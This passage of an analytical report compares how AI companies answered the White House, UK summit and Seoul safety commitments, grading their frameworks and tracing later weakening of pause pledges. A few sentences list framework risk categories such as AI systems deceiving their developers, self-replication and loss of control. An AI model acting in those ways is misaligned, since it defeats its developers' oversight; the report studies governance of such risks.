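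One of their examples separates wording from other causes. On the accord's website, Google wrote that it supported "media literacy efforts", and the reviewers rated its commitment to public education as partly met. In its letter to Senator Warner, Google cited €25 million of funding and described the election information it showed to users, and the reviewers rated the same commitment as met. The company and the promise were the same, so the difference must come from the setting. Google may have taken more care over a senator's questions.

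### After January 2025

The White House commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

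Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop reported that only a handful of companies had commented publicly on whether they would keep the White House commitments. Google and Palantir sent the Brennan Center their accounts on 17 January, three days before Trump took office. Palantir wrote that its focus "has been – and remains" on providing infrastructure for responsible AI, which it presented as carrying out the spirit of the commitments.

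Amazon replied eight days after the inauguration. Schrantz wrote that the company continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments". This describes Amazon's current work and makes no new promise, so Amazon could have stopped the next day without making the statement false.

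## What did companies write when the UK asked about nine areas?

The UK government asked companies when they would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying their models, but only Anthropic had a published policy on this. The government also asked for response times, but six of the seven companies gave none. Its influence is clearest in the answers about training data, where companies wrote mostly about privacy and copyright, two concerns the government had named in its question.

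### What the government asked

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, made the request in September 2023. Google DeepMind's answer (2023) mentions "questions in your letter", so companies received more than a list of headings. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) seems to reproduce the questions. Each of its nine sections starts with a paragraph addressed to the company, with phrases such as "please describe", before Amazon's own text begins.

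The government's questions were more demanding than the headings, and a company that answered them in full would have had to give conditions and numbers. Under capability scaling, the government asked for any draft or final policy for managing more capable models, including when the company would "consider it unsafe to continue". On vulnerabilities and misuse, it asked about processes "including response times", and on misuse it also asked how companies measured whether their monitoring worked.

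Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI share three headings that differ from the ones the government published on 27 October:

| Published heading | Heading in the three companies' answers |
|---|---|
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Reporting structure for vulnerabilities found after model release |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse |
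| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Priority research and investment on societal, safety and security risks |

Amazon's headings are close to the ones on the right. Four companies would hardly have arrived at such similar wording independently, so it probably comes from Donelan's letter. There is another clue in Google DeepMind's cross-references. They put misuse monitoring in section 5, security in section 6 and an image watermark in section 7, which doesn't match the company's own contents list but does match the order of Amazon's questions. Google DeepMind had probably drafted nine separate answers in the letter's order before it merged two of them. (It also wrote that Donelan had asked about "7 areas", which looks like a slip, since it covered all nine.)

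The government seems to have revised the headings during October. Microsoft (2023) used the older heading for vulnerabilities but the newer wording for misuse and research, so it probably learned of the change shortly before publication. Anthropic first sent its answers on 5 October, but its web page uses the newer headings, so it may have relabelled the answers to match the summit's website. On that website, the UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023) page lists every company's policy under the same nine headings, including policies that companies had organised differently. Meta has an entry under each heading, including one for a three-word answer.

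### Had companies seen the detailed list?

The UK government's 27 October paper breaks the nine areas into 42 practices. Most of the companies had probably not seen this list when they wrote their answers. Anthropic's letter predates it, and the questions in Amazon's document contain no list of practices. The government also presented the paper partly as a guide for people reading the companies' policies, which suggests it expected the policies to exist already.

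Some companies may still have seen a draft, since Microsoft seems to have known the new headings early.

Inflection is the exception. It was not among the six companies that the government's 27 October press release named as publishing policies. Inflection (2023) is dated 30 October and uses the published headings in a different order. The company could have read all 42 practices first, but it would have had only three days to rewrite its policy around them.

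### When would a company stop?

Anthropic answered the question about unsafe conditions with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels. If tests show that a model has reached level 3, Anthropic has to pause until it meets the security and other standards for that level and has defined level 4.

How firm this was is debatable. Soares and Gray's critique of the companies' answers, posted on the forum LessWrong, set off a long argument about it. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic could satisfy the policy by improving its security and publishing a document about level 4, neither of which would necessarily force it to stop. Another replied that such policies are conditional pauses by design, and that a company which meets the standard early enough never has to pause. Both readings fit the text, and the disagreement is about whether a conditional pause counts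 as a commitment to stop.

OpenAI, which was still writing its policy, replaced the government's heading with the policy's name, "Preparedness Framework". It said it avoided the word "scaling" because a model's abilities can increase dramatically with little change in scale. It listed the risks it planned to track, including cyberattacks and biological threats, but gave no thresholds. People who read the answer in October 2023 quoted a different name, "Risk-Informed Development Policy", so OpenAI must have edited the text later. The online answers are therefore not always what the government received.

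Microsoft mostly referred readers to OpenAI, whose models it was deploying. It did describe a Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had run together since 2021. The board reviews any model above certain capability thresholds before release, but Microsoft didn't disclose the thresholds. According to OpenAI, the board deals with decisions to deploy models but not to train them, so it covers only part of what the government had asked about.

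Google DeepMind wrote the most detailed answer among the companies without a finished policy. It was considering a system that would assign each model to a risk category before training, check during training that the model wasn't exceeding its predicted performance, and let an expert committee adjust the category afterwards. Google DeepMind set no thresholds, and argued elsewhere in its answer that deciding what counts as "safe enough" is a value judgement that someone has to make "in a legitimate way". The company may have described an unfinished process because the government had invited drafts.

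The other three answers are thinner:

- Amazon wrote that its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with access to the internet alone. It then raised questions about how to define a capability, without saying what result would make it stop.
- Inflection promised a "disciplined, phased approach" and used most of the answer to introduce its other eight. Under the next heading it added that a model which fails its internal evaluations can't launch, but it didn't give the pass mark.
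- Meta described a decade of research on safer AI and its support for the White House commitments. It gave no thresholds and no conditions for stopping.

When a government minister asked the companies directly, their answers included only one published policy, which predated the request. All of these companies except Inflection appear in METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, but they had signed the Seoul commitments by then.

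### Vulnerabilities and misuse

In their answers, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave neither a response time in hours or days nor a figure for how well their misuse monitoring worked. OpenAI came closest to acknowledging the request for a response time when it wrote that it was continuing to "reduce response time", but it did not give the current one.

Companies gave more detail about bug bounties. Microsoft had launched an AI bounty programme that month with awards of up to $15,000, starting with its Bing chatbot. Inflection had a closed pilot and planned to open it more widely before the end of the year, one of the few promises in any of the answers with a date. These companies were willing to publish numbers, so they probably left out response times by choice, or because they had no fixed target, more than because they generally disliked giving details.

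How much a company wrote about misuse depended partly on its business. Amazon, which sells access to models through its cloud service, described automated filters on what users type and what models produce, along with its right to suspend customers. Inflection, which ran its own chatbot, described "tripwire" systems that alert on-call staff when someone seems to be trying to get around its safeguards.

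Meta lets the public download its Llama 2 model, so it can't monitor what people do with their copies. This could explain why it wrote "See response above" under the misuse heading. But Meta also runs AI features in its own apps, and under the training data heading, it wrote that it uses "automated technology and people to review interactions" with them, for reasons including privacy and better performance. That is relevant to monitoring, and a reader who looked only under the misuse heading would have missed it.

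Google DeepMind combined vulnerabilities and misuse because it considered them closely connected. It gave AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as an example of tracking how people use a released system. It reported more than a million users and potentially trillions of dollars in savings for researchers. Gray objected that the company had counted AlphaFold's benefits without discussing whether anyone was using it to design harmful proteins. His objection appears in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, the version of the critique on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website.

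### The other five areas

The remaining headings all attracted a mixture of checkable and uncheckable statements.

| Area | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red teaming | OpenAI: GPT-4 shortened some research on weapons by several hours | Amazon: tests for a "broad set of possible risks" |
| Reporting and information sharing | Microsoft: will publish a transparency report every year | Google DeepMind: "working to evolve our disclosure practices" |
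| Security | OpenAI: shares the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft | Inflection: measures are "competitive with the best standards in the field" |
| AI-generated material | Google DeepMind: launched a test version of its SynthID image watermark in August 2023 | Amazon: "actively exploring mechanisms" |
| Research on risks | Microsoft: chose 125 projects at 75 institutions for its grant programme | Meta: a research community that "fosters transparency, innovation, and collaboration" |

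Most of the checkable statements describe things companies had already done. Companies can more easily be specific about a watermark that exists than about a safety process that might exist next year, so headings about established work were more likely to get specific answers than the one on capability scaling.

Companies also interpreted the broader headings to suit themselves. On research, the government asked about "societal, safety and security risks". Amazon wrote largely about fairness, including a $20 million programme it had funded with the US National Science Foundation. Inflection wrote about psychology, because it was building an AI companion. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes giving outside researchers access to its Claude model since 2022, which is non-financial support of the kind the government had asked companies to include.

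The companies' answers on security reflect their histories. Amazon described its data centres at length, including the time limits on staff access. Anthropic is a much younger company, and Gray thought it could point only to its advocacy for stronger security.

Only Google DeepMind added a section on uses of AI in science and climate policy, which it called "AI for Good". It welcomed "the opportunity to identify areas where AI can help", so Donelan's letter may have invited this material. If the letter didn't, the company restored a subject from the White House list that the UK had dropped.

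### Traces of the White House commitments

Six of the answers, all except Anthropic's, refer to the commitments the companies made at the White House in July. Anthropic's individual pages are harder to compare. Microsoft included a chart that matched the UK's nine areas to its July commitments, and marked at the start of each section which commitments applied. Google DeepMind cited the fourth commitment by number when it described its bug bounties. OpenAI listed what it had done "since making the voluntary commitments", such as publishing a report on its image generator DALL-E 3.

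OpenAI's answer on red teaming listed four risks that outsiders had tested GPT-4 for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the use of tools and self-replication. The White House commitments include all four. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the commitments, so the tests can't have been a response to the White House. The White House may well have based its list partly on tests like these.

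The July White House commitments gave companies text they could reuse. Meta's repeated paragraph is the extreme case. Under the headings on reporting, vulnerabilities and security, Meta followed that paragraph with a quotation from the matching commitment. For misuse monitoring, which the UK had added to the list, Meta had no matching commitment to quote and wrote "See response above".

### Data input controls

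The companies' answers on training data look evasive when judged against the government's published explanation of that heading, but much less so when judged against the question the companies seem to have received.

The UK government's published explanation was about data that could make a model more dangerous, which might include detailed material on making pathogens. The question in Amazon's document is instead about how the company collects, curates and manages access to data throughout a model's life. It lists "concerns of privacy, copyright, and bias, among others" but doesn't mention dangerous capabilities.

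| Company | Main subjects of its answer | What it screened training data for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Customers' data, bias | Bias, toxicity, legal problems |
| Google DeepMind | Internal approval of datasets | Compliance with the law and its own AI principles |
| Inflection | Review by its lawyers and chief executive | Not specified |
| Meta | Users' privacy | Websites that often share personal information |
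| Microsoft | Customers' data, copyright | Suitability and inclusiveness |
| OpenAI | Sources of data, opt-outs for creators | Hate speech, adult content, personal information, spam |

None of these six companies described removing data to make a model less dangerous. Amazon came closest, though under the separate heading of misuse, where it wrote that it screens out data that "could compromise the reliability or safety of our models".

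The government's question named copyright, so OpenAI's passage on opt-outs for website owners and artists was a relevant answer. So was Microsoft's promise to defend customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants. Both look volunteered to someone who reads only the published heading, because the government published the answers with an explanation that didn't fit the question.

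Outside reviewers thought Anthropic had taken the heading to mean only its users' data, and so had left out how it collects and audits training data. If Anthropic received the same question as Amazon, the misreading is partly understandable, because the question covered data from after a model's release. But the question also named pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from very large datasets, so Anthropic would still have left out something the government asked about.

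This is the best evidence in the UK exercise that a requester's wording affects what companies write. But companies might have written about privacy and copyright anyway, because they face legal claims over both and so had policies ready to describe. Inflection's answer also counts against a strong effect, because its data section doesn't cover dangerous capabilities even though it came out after the government had published its explanation.

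### Scoring the answers

Two groups judged the answers within days, using different standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared them with the government's 42 practices. Their paper, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, is hosted by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Soares and Gray asked in their MIRI post whether the policies were any good. Neither group assessed Inflection.

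| Company | Score in the Cambridge review | Where it mainly lost points | Soares's rank | Gray's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Data input controls | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | Security; misuse | 6 | 6 |

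The Cambridge review involved 15 people, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and technical safety. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned or checked every score. If the totals are whole numbers, OpenAI scored one point below Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the order of those three means very little.

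Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave two examples of practices that no company met. One was inviting outsiders to assess training data and sharing the results of data audits. The other was preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including being ready to quickly withdraw a model or return to an earlier version. Google DeepMind did mention tracking models in a way that "enables rollbacks", but only as something it might require for riskier models in future.

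The reviewers gave "Conduct research to advance AI safety" as an example of a practice that every company met. They suspected that the government had written it too broadly and recommended tightening it. Meta and Anthropic both satisfy it in full despite the gap of 34 percentage points between them, so it doesn't help anyone compare companies.

Both of the unmet practices belong to areas that the UK had added to the White House list. The UK had also added capability scaling, where three companies lost most of their points, and data input controls, where Anthropic lost most of its points. The companies therefore did worst on the subjects newest to government templates. They may have had less practice in writing about these subjects, or the UK may have added them because companies were doing too little.

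A more basic problem with the scores is that the reviewers marked companies against a list that most of them had probably not seen. A company that answered Donelan's question on data in full could still have scored zero for not inviting outside audits, though the question's only mention of them was the word "audit" in its heading. The reviewers also went further than the UK government by calling all 42 practices "best practice". The government had been careful not to recommend "any particular combination of policies", and had warned that some practices might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

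Some marks also depended on terminology. Amazon lost points partly because it didn't mention model cards, short documents about a model's uses and limits. It had described its "AI Service Cards", which contain much the same information about a service, though the card for its Titan models wasn't ready.

### Were the policies any good?

Soares thought none of the six companies was close to adequate, and he would have given them all an F. He wants an indefinite pause in progress towards smarter-than-human AI, so a company could follow all 42 practices and still fail by his standard.

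Even so, both sets of judgements put Amazon and Meta last by every measure. They disagree mainly about OpenAI. The Cambridge reviewers marked it down because it hadn't published its scaling policy, while Soares and Gray gave it credit for admitting that current methods won't control AI systems much smarter than people and for proposing research on the problem. The UK's list had no practice under which a company would get credit specifically for this admission.

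The rankings were less settled than the table suggests. Soares had only skimmed the answers and at first put Microsoft above Google DeepMind, until Gray, who had read them more closely, persuaded him otherwise. Gray argued partly that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, but this was wrong. Microsoft wrote, in one easily missed sentence of a long document, that outside experts would test its future models for dangerous capabilities "related to biosecurity and cybersecurity".

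Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from the answers alone. He argued that a reader has little to evaluate unless a company disputes the question or writes something obviously foolish. In his example, one company offered bug bounties of up to $15,000 and another up to $20,000. He asked whether the difference mattered, and whether a company that gave no figure was paying more or less than either. These figures are among the most specific statements in the exercise, but a reader can learn almost nothing from them about which company is safer. Gray concluded that a proper evaluation would have to draw on the companies' track records and their other statements.

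## Did the Seoul commitments cause companies to write safety frameworks?

The Seoul commitments probably led several companies to write frameworks, but they had much less effect on how strict the frameworks are and which dangers they cover. Three of the twenty signers had a framework before the May 2024 summit. Nine more had published one by March 2025, close to the deadline they had accepted. As of December 2025, the other eight had not published the kind of document they had promised.

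### What signers agreed to

The UK and South Korean governments grouped the eight commitments under three outcomes. Companies should manage the risks of their frontier models effectively (I–V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders (VII and VIII). Signers promised to show they were doing this by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

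Under the Seoul commitments, a framework has to cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. The thresholds need a justification and specific examples. In Commitment IV, the firmest, a company promises "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds.

The governments left the hardest decisions to the companies. The text contains no numbers and doesn't name any severe risks, so a company could choose biological weapons, fraud or anything else it considered severe. Companies could base their thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people use the model. They should get input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". In practice, each company decides what level of risk is intolerable and then judges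 whether its own model has reached it.

Signers also kept the right to change their minds. Their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

### Who published, and when

| Record | Signers |
|---|---|
| Framework before the summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
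| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Google DeepMind only just belongs in the first row, because it published its framework four days before the summit and may well have known what the governments were about to announce.

The March 2025 edition of the comparison by METR (2025) already lists all nine companies in the second row, so any that missed the deadline missed it by weeks, except xAI, which published a draft in February and its final version on 20 August, six months late. METR's twelve do not include IBM or Samsung. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

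METR's count had not changed by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence collected until June 2026, covers two of the six companies in the last row, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It found that neither had published a framework.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments added the four late signers to the official page on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit, when the companies' safety frameworks were due. Nvidia and Magic have frameworks, but MiniMax and 01.AI missed the deadline and still don't have them.

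### How much of this was due to Seoul?

The timing is fairly good evidence that the deadline mattered. Companies published nine frameworks in the ten months after the Seoul summit, and no signer published a first framework in the nine months after that. If companies had mainly been imitating their rivals, they had no obvious reason to stop just after the Paris summit. California's law on frameworks can't explain the cluster, because the governor signed it in September 2025. The EU's AI Act is a better explanation, since companies already knew that European rules were coming.

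Meta's record suggests the same. Its 2023 answer to the UK government had neither thresholds nor conditions for stopping. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), published on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit, has both. The framework cites the Seoul commitments in its first sentence and covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a phrase from the Seoul text.

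Citing a commitment doesn't prove that it caused the framework, though. OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework "one more way" of meeting its White House commitments, but those commitments never mentioned the thresholds that the framework set. Meta's citation is more convincing because the Seoul governments did ask for thresholds, and Meta had none the previous time a government raised the subject.

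The Seoul commitments can't have caused companies to write the early frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 framework already allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Seoul's commitment IV, made five months later, is much the same promise.

Chinese companies are the nearest thing to a comparison group. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't, but none of the five has a safety framework. Signing made no visible difference in China, possibly because companies there pay more attention to their own government. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all signed a separate set of safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The comparison isn't possible outside China because the leading American developers all signed the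 Seoul commitments.

The Seoul text also doesn't account for which dangers the frameworks cover. According to METR, eleven of the twelve address chemical or biological weapons and at least ten address cyberattacks, although the governments named neither in it. The White House and OpenAI's first framework had both named these dangers in 2023. The later companies seem to have written their frameworks because of Seoul but taken the list of dangers from older documents or from each other.

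The safety framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. The Seoul text allowed Cohere to leave out AI systems that copy themselves, and the company did so because it considers studies of the danger limited in their "methodological maturity and transparency".

### The frameworks compared with the text

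METR records only whether each framework contains an element. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades how fully each framework covers its elements, scoring the same twelve companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. The table combines the two sources.

| Seoul commitment | Usually present | Thin or absent |
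|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Nine say something about when they test | Seven score 10% or less on how often they test |
| II. Set thresholds | Nine have capability thresholds | None documents how it decided what level of risk to accept |
| III. Plan safeguards | All have safeguards for deployment; eleven cover security of weights | None gives a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse |
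| IV. Stop if safeguards fall short | Nine cover deployment, eight cover development | Only six cover both, and none scores above 50% for its promise to stop |
| V. Keep improving | All say they will update the framework | No firm schedule for most kinds of review |
| VI. Assign responsibility | All address accountability | Only G42 has a management committee dedicated to AI risk |
| VII. Be transparent | Most list the risks they cover | Seven score 25% or less on sharing information with governments and other companies |
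| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Several mention outside experts | None promises not to interfere with what outside evaluators report |

METR and Stelling and colleagues reach different conclusions about commitment I because they set different standards. METR found that nine frameworks mention the timing of tests, but Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule, and at most five could have scored above 10%. A company can therefore satisfy the Seoul text with a sentence that gives outsiders little to check. Naver's schedule is unusually clear, with tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

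Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, three of the twelve companies, have no capability thresholds. They haven't necessarily failed to meet commitment II, which requires thresholds for intolerable risk but lets signers define them in other ways. Nvidia calculates risk from likelihood, severity and how easily people would notice the problem, though it is debatable whether that amounts to a threshold for intolerable risk.

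Commitment IV covers both developing and deploying a model. By METR's count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have conditions for halting both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for halting development, and Cohere has them for neither.

The overall grades are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. But Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Seoul text, and they describe the standard as aspirational, so a company could keep every Seoul promise and still score badly. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

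A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so most frameworks are weaker than they need to be, even by the industry's own standards. The gap is widest for governance, where the median score is 20% and the best combination would score 75%. Companies can adopt the risk committees and audits that banks use, but nobody yet has a good way to calculate how much risk from an AI model is acceptable.

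One omission suggests that the template had some influence on content. In 2023 OpenAI promised a permanent process for finding "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks of kinds that nobody had yet listed. The Seoul commitments didn't specifically include this. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's review scored above 10% for it, including OpenAI, which had dropped the dedicated process by the second version of its framework. If the governments had made it a ninth commitment, most companies would probably have written at least a paragraph on it.

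### Meta's framework as an example

Meta's 2025 framework covers two kinds of risk, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It starts from catastrophic outcomes rather than from what a model can do. For each kind of risk, Meta lists three such outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether its model would enable an essential step in any of those scenarios.

One cyber outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows best security practice. Another is the automatic discovery and use of serious software flaws before defenders can fix them. The biological outcomes range from low-skilled people making known weapons of medium impact to experts developing new ones of high impact. These are specific examples of intolerable situations, as commitment II requires, and few other companies give examples this concrete.

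Meta then sorts models into three levels:

| Level | The model's effect | Meta's response | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards a scenario | Release | Depends on how Meta releases the model |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Do not release | Access for a core research team, with protection against hacking |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop development | Access for a few experts, with protection as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

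The phrase "commercially practicable" applies only at the critical level. Meta promises to protect a high-risk model against hacking without mentioning cost, but for a critical model, which thieves would want most, it can decide that some protection costs too much. The phrase "technically feasible" would have been enough to account for the fact that no company can guarantee security against a determined government, though Meta's lawyers may have added "commercially practicable" just to be careful. The Seoul text calls for "robust" security controls and has no exception for cost.

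The word "uniquely" also narrows Meta's promise, because Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario that another company's model already makes possible. Meta's wider criteria similarly exclude any outcome that someone could already achieve with existing tools.

When a model reaches the critical level, Meta pauses development and investigates whether anything else would still prevent the disaster. If it finds another barrier, it adds new scenarios to the framework, tests the model again and may move the model to a lower level. This is reasonable if the first scenario was badly chosen, but it also lets Meta revise its definition of intolerable risk just after one of its models has met it.

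Meta says the science of evaluation can't yet provide definitive numbers for how much a model helps an attacker, so senior managers approve the final assessment. Outsiders would find it hard to dispute that assessment.

Even so, the framework is much more specific than anything Meta told the UK government in 2023. A journalist could ask whether a particular model helps people carry out one of Meta's biological scenarios, and an employee could point to the words "do not release".

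### Do these documents keep the promise?

Stelling and colleagues describe the twelve companies as having fulfilled their commitment to publish. On this view, the companies promised at Seoul to produce a document on certain subjects, and its quality is a separate matter. The text of the commitments partly supports this reading, because the governments left so many choices open.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, took the stricter view that a company has to satisfy every part of the promise. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) said that most of the sixteen original signers had failed, naming Mistral, Meta and xAI. Its executive director still called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward", and the group credited many of the published policies with addressing serious dangers, such as biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their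 developers.

The escape clauses are the strongest evidence for the stricter view. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do little for society if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. That may be correct, but commitment IV has no exception for what competitors do, and such an exception weakens a commitment most when competition is most intense.

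Several companies have comparable clauses. In the version of its policy in force during 2025, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, although xAI hasn't promised to halt anything.

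It is also unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and their own accounts are weak evidence without outside checks. In a November 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own answer to a survey. But Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had released Grok 4 that summer without a model card, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results.

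A template that asks for a document rewards companies that write good documents, and companies' grades differ depending on whether reviewers look at text or behaviour. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks and put Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%). The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which also covers testing, research and governance, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

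Mistral, which has no safety framework to grade, objected to that index. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that the approach penalises companies that release their weights, because its customers can build the safety controls they need. That argument doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework in 2024. Meta, which was also releasing weights at the time, wrote one.

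### Did the content last?

Many of the promises got weaker within about two years. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its worries. But the changes in wording are easy to check, in some cases without making any judgment about the risks.

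xAI's changes are among the plainest. Its February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. In the August version xAI "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing is gone. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that xAI removed the thresholds in August.

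Google DeepMind's third version, also from 2025, is vaguer than its second in several places. In the second version, one threshold covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The third version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and it now lets the company compare its models with competitors' when deciding whether a release is acceptable.

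Some companies added risks when they revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and models that work against their developers' instructions. Meta's second version, from April 2026, added loss of control to its two original risk categories. But the reviewers complained that Meta had weakened its commitment to pause and didn't disclose its thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Companies seem more willing to add risks to their frameworks than to commit to pausing.

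Clauses about competitors also make each framework depend on the others. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still follow their own rules. Stelling and colleagues cite a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals use weaker safeguards.

#### Anthropic's third version

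On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped what PC Gamer called its "core commitment", the 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some outside review, and an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the remaining commitment as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

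Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which never came. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

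Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. He thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that a company should set ambitious goals instead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the episode as a matter of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

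Anthropic's reasoning has some force, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals don't pause too. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and in 2024, when it signed the Seoul commitments. The difference was that Anthropic had become less hopeful that other companies and governments would follow.

Whether the new version breaks the Seoul commitments depends on how they are read. Under commitment IV, a company must not develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors do, and a promise to consider pausing is weaker than that. But signers may change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" if they give their reasons, which arguably lets a company revise even commitment IV. Anthropic gave its reasons, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and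 Google DeepMind. Those two companies did worse on this point, although Anthropic gave up more.

Anthropic has kept changing the policy. According to its list of versions, the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors. In October the company announced plans for another policy, on the speed of AI development, which is due by 15 January 2027 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

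In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it did so to let safety and security measures keep up. The company announced the pause in an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. The pause covers general release, whereas the old promise also covered training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. None of the twelve companies' frameworks is known to have forced a company to pause.

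## What did the Hiroshima questionnaire draw out, and what did its questions miss?

Companies had to answer every question in the Hiroshima questionnaire, but their answers contained few numbers, partly because the OECD asked for hardly any. The questionnaire had no question about capability thresholds, pausing, or losing control of a model, though developers of the most capable models described their thresholds anyway. The questions had their clearest effect on a subject other than safety. Two of them named the UN's development goals, and companies linked their projects to those goals.

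### The first version

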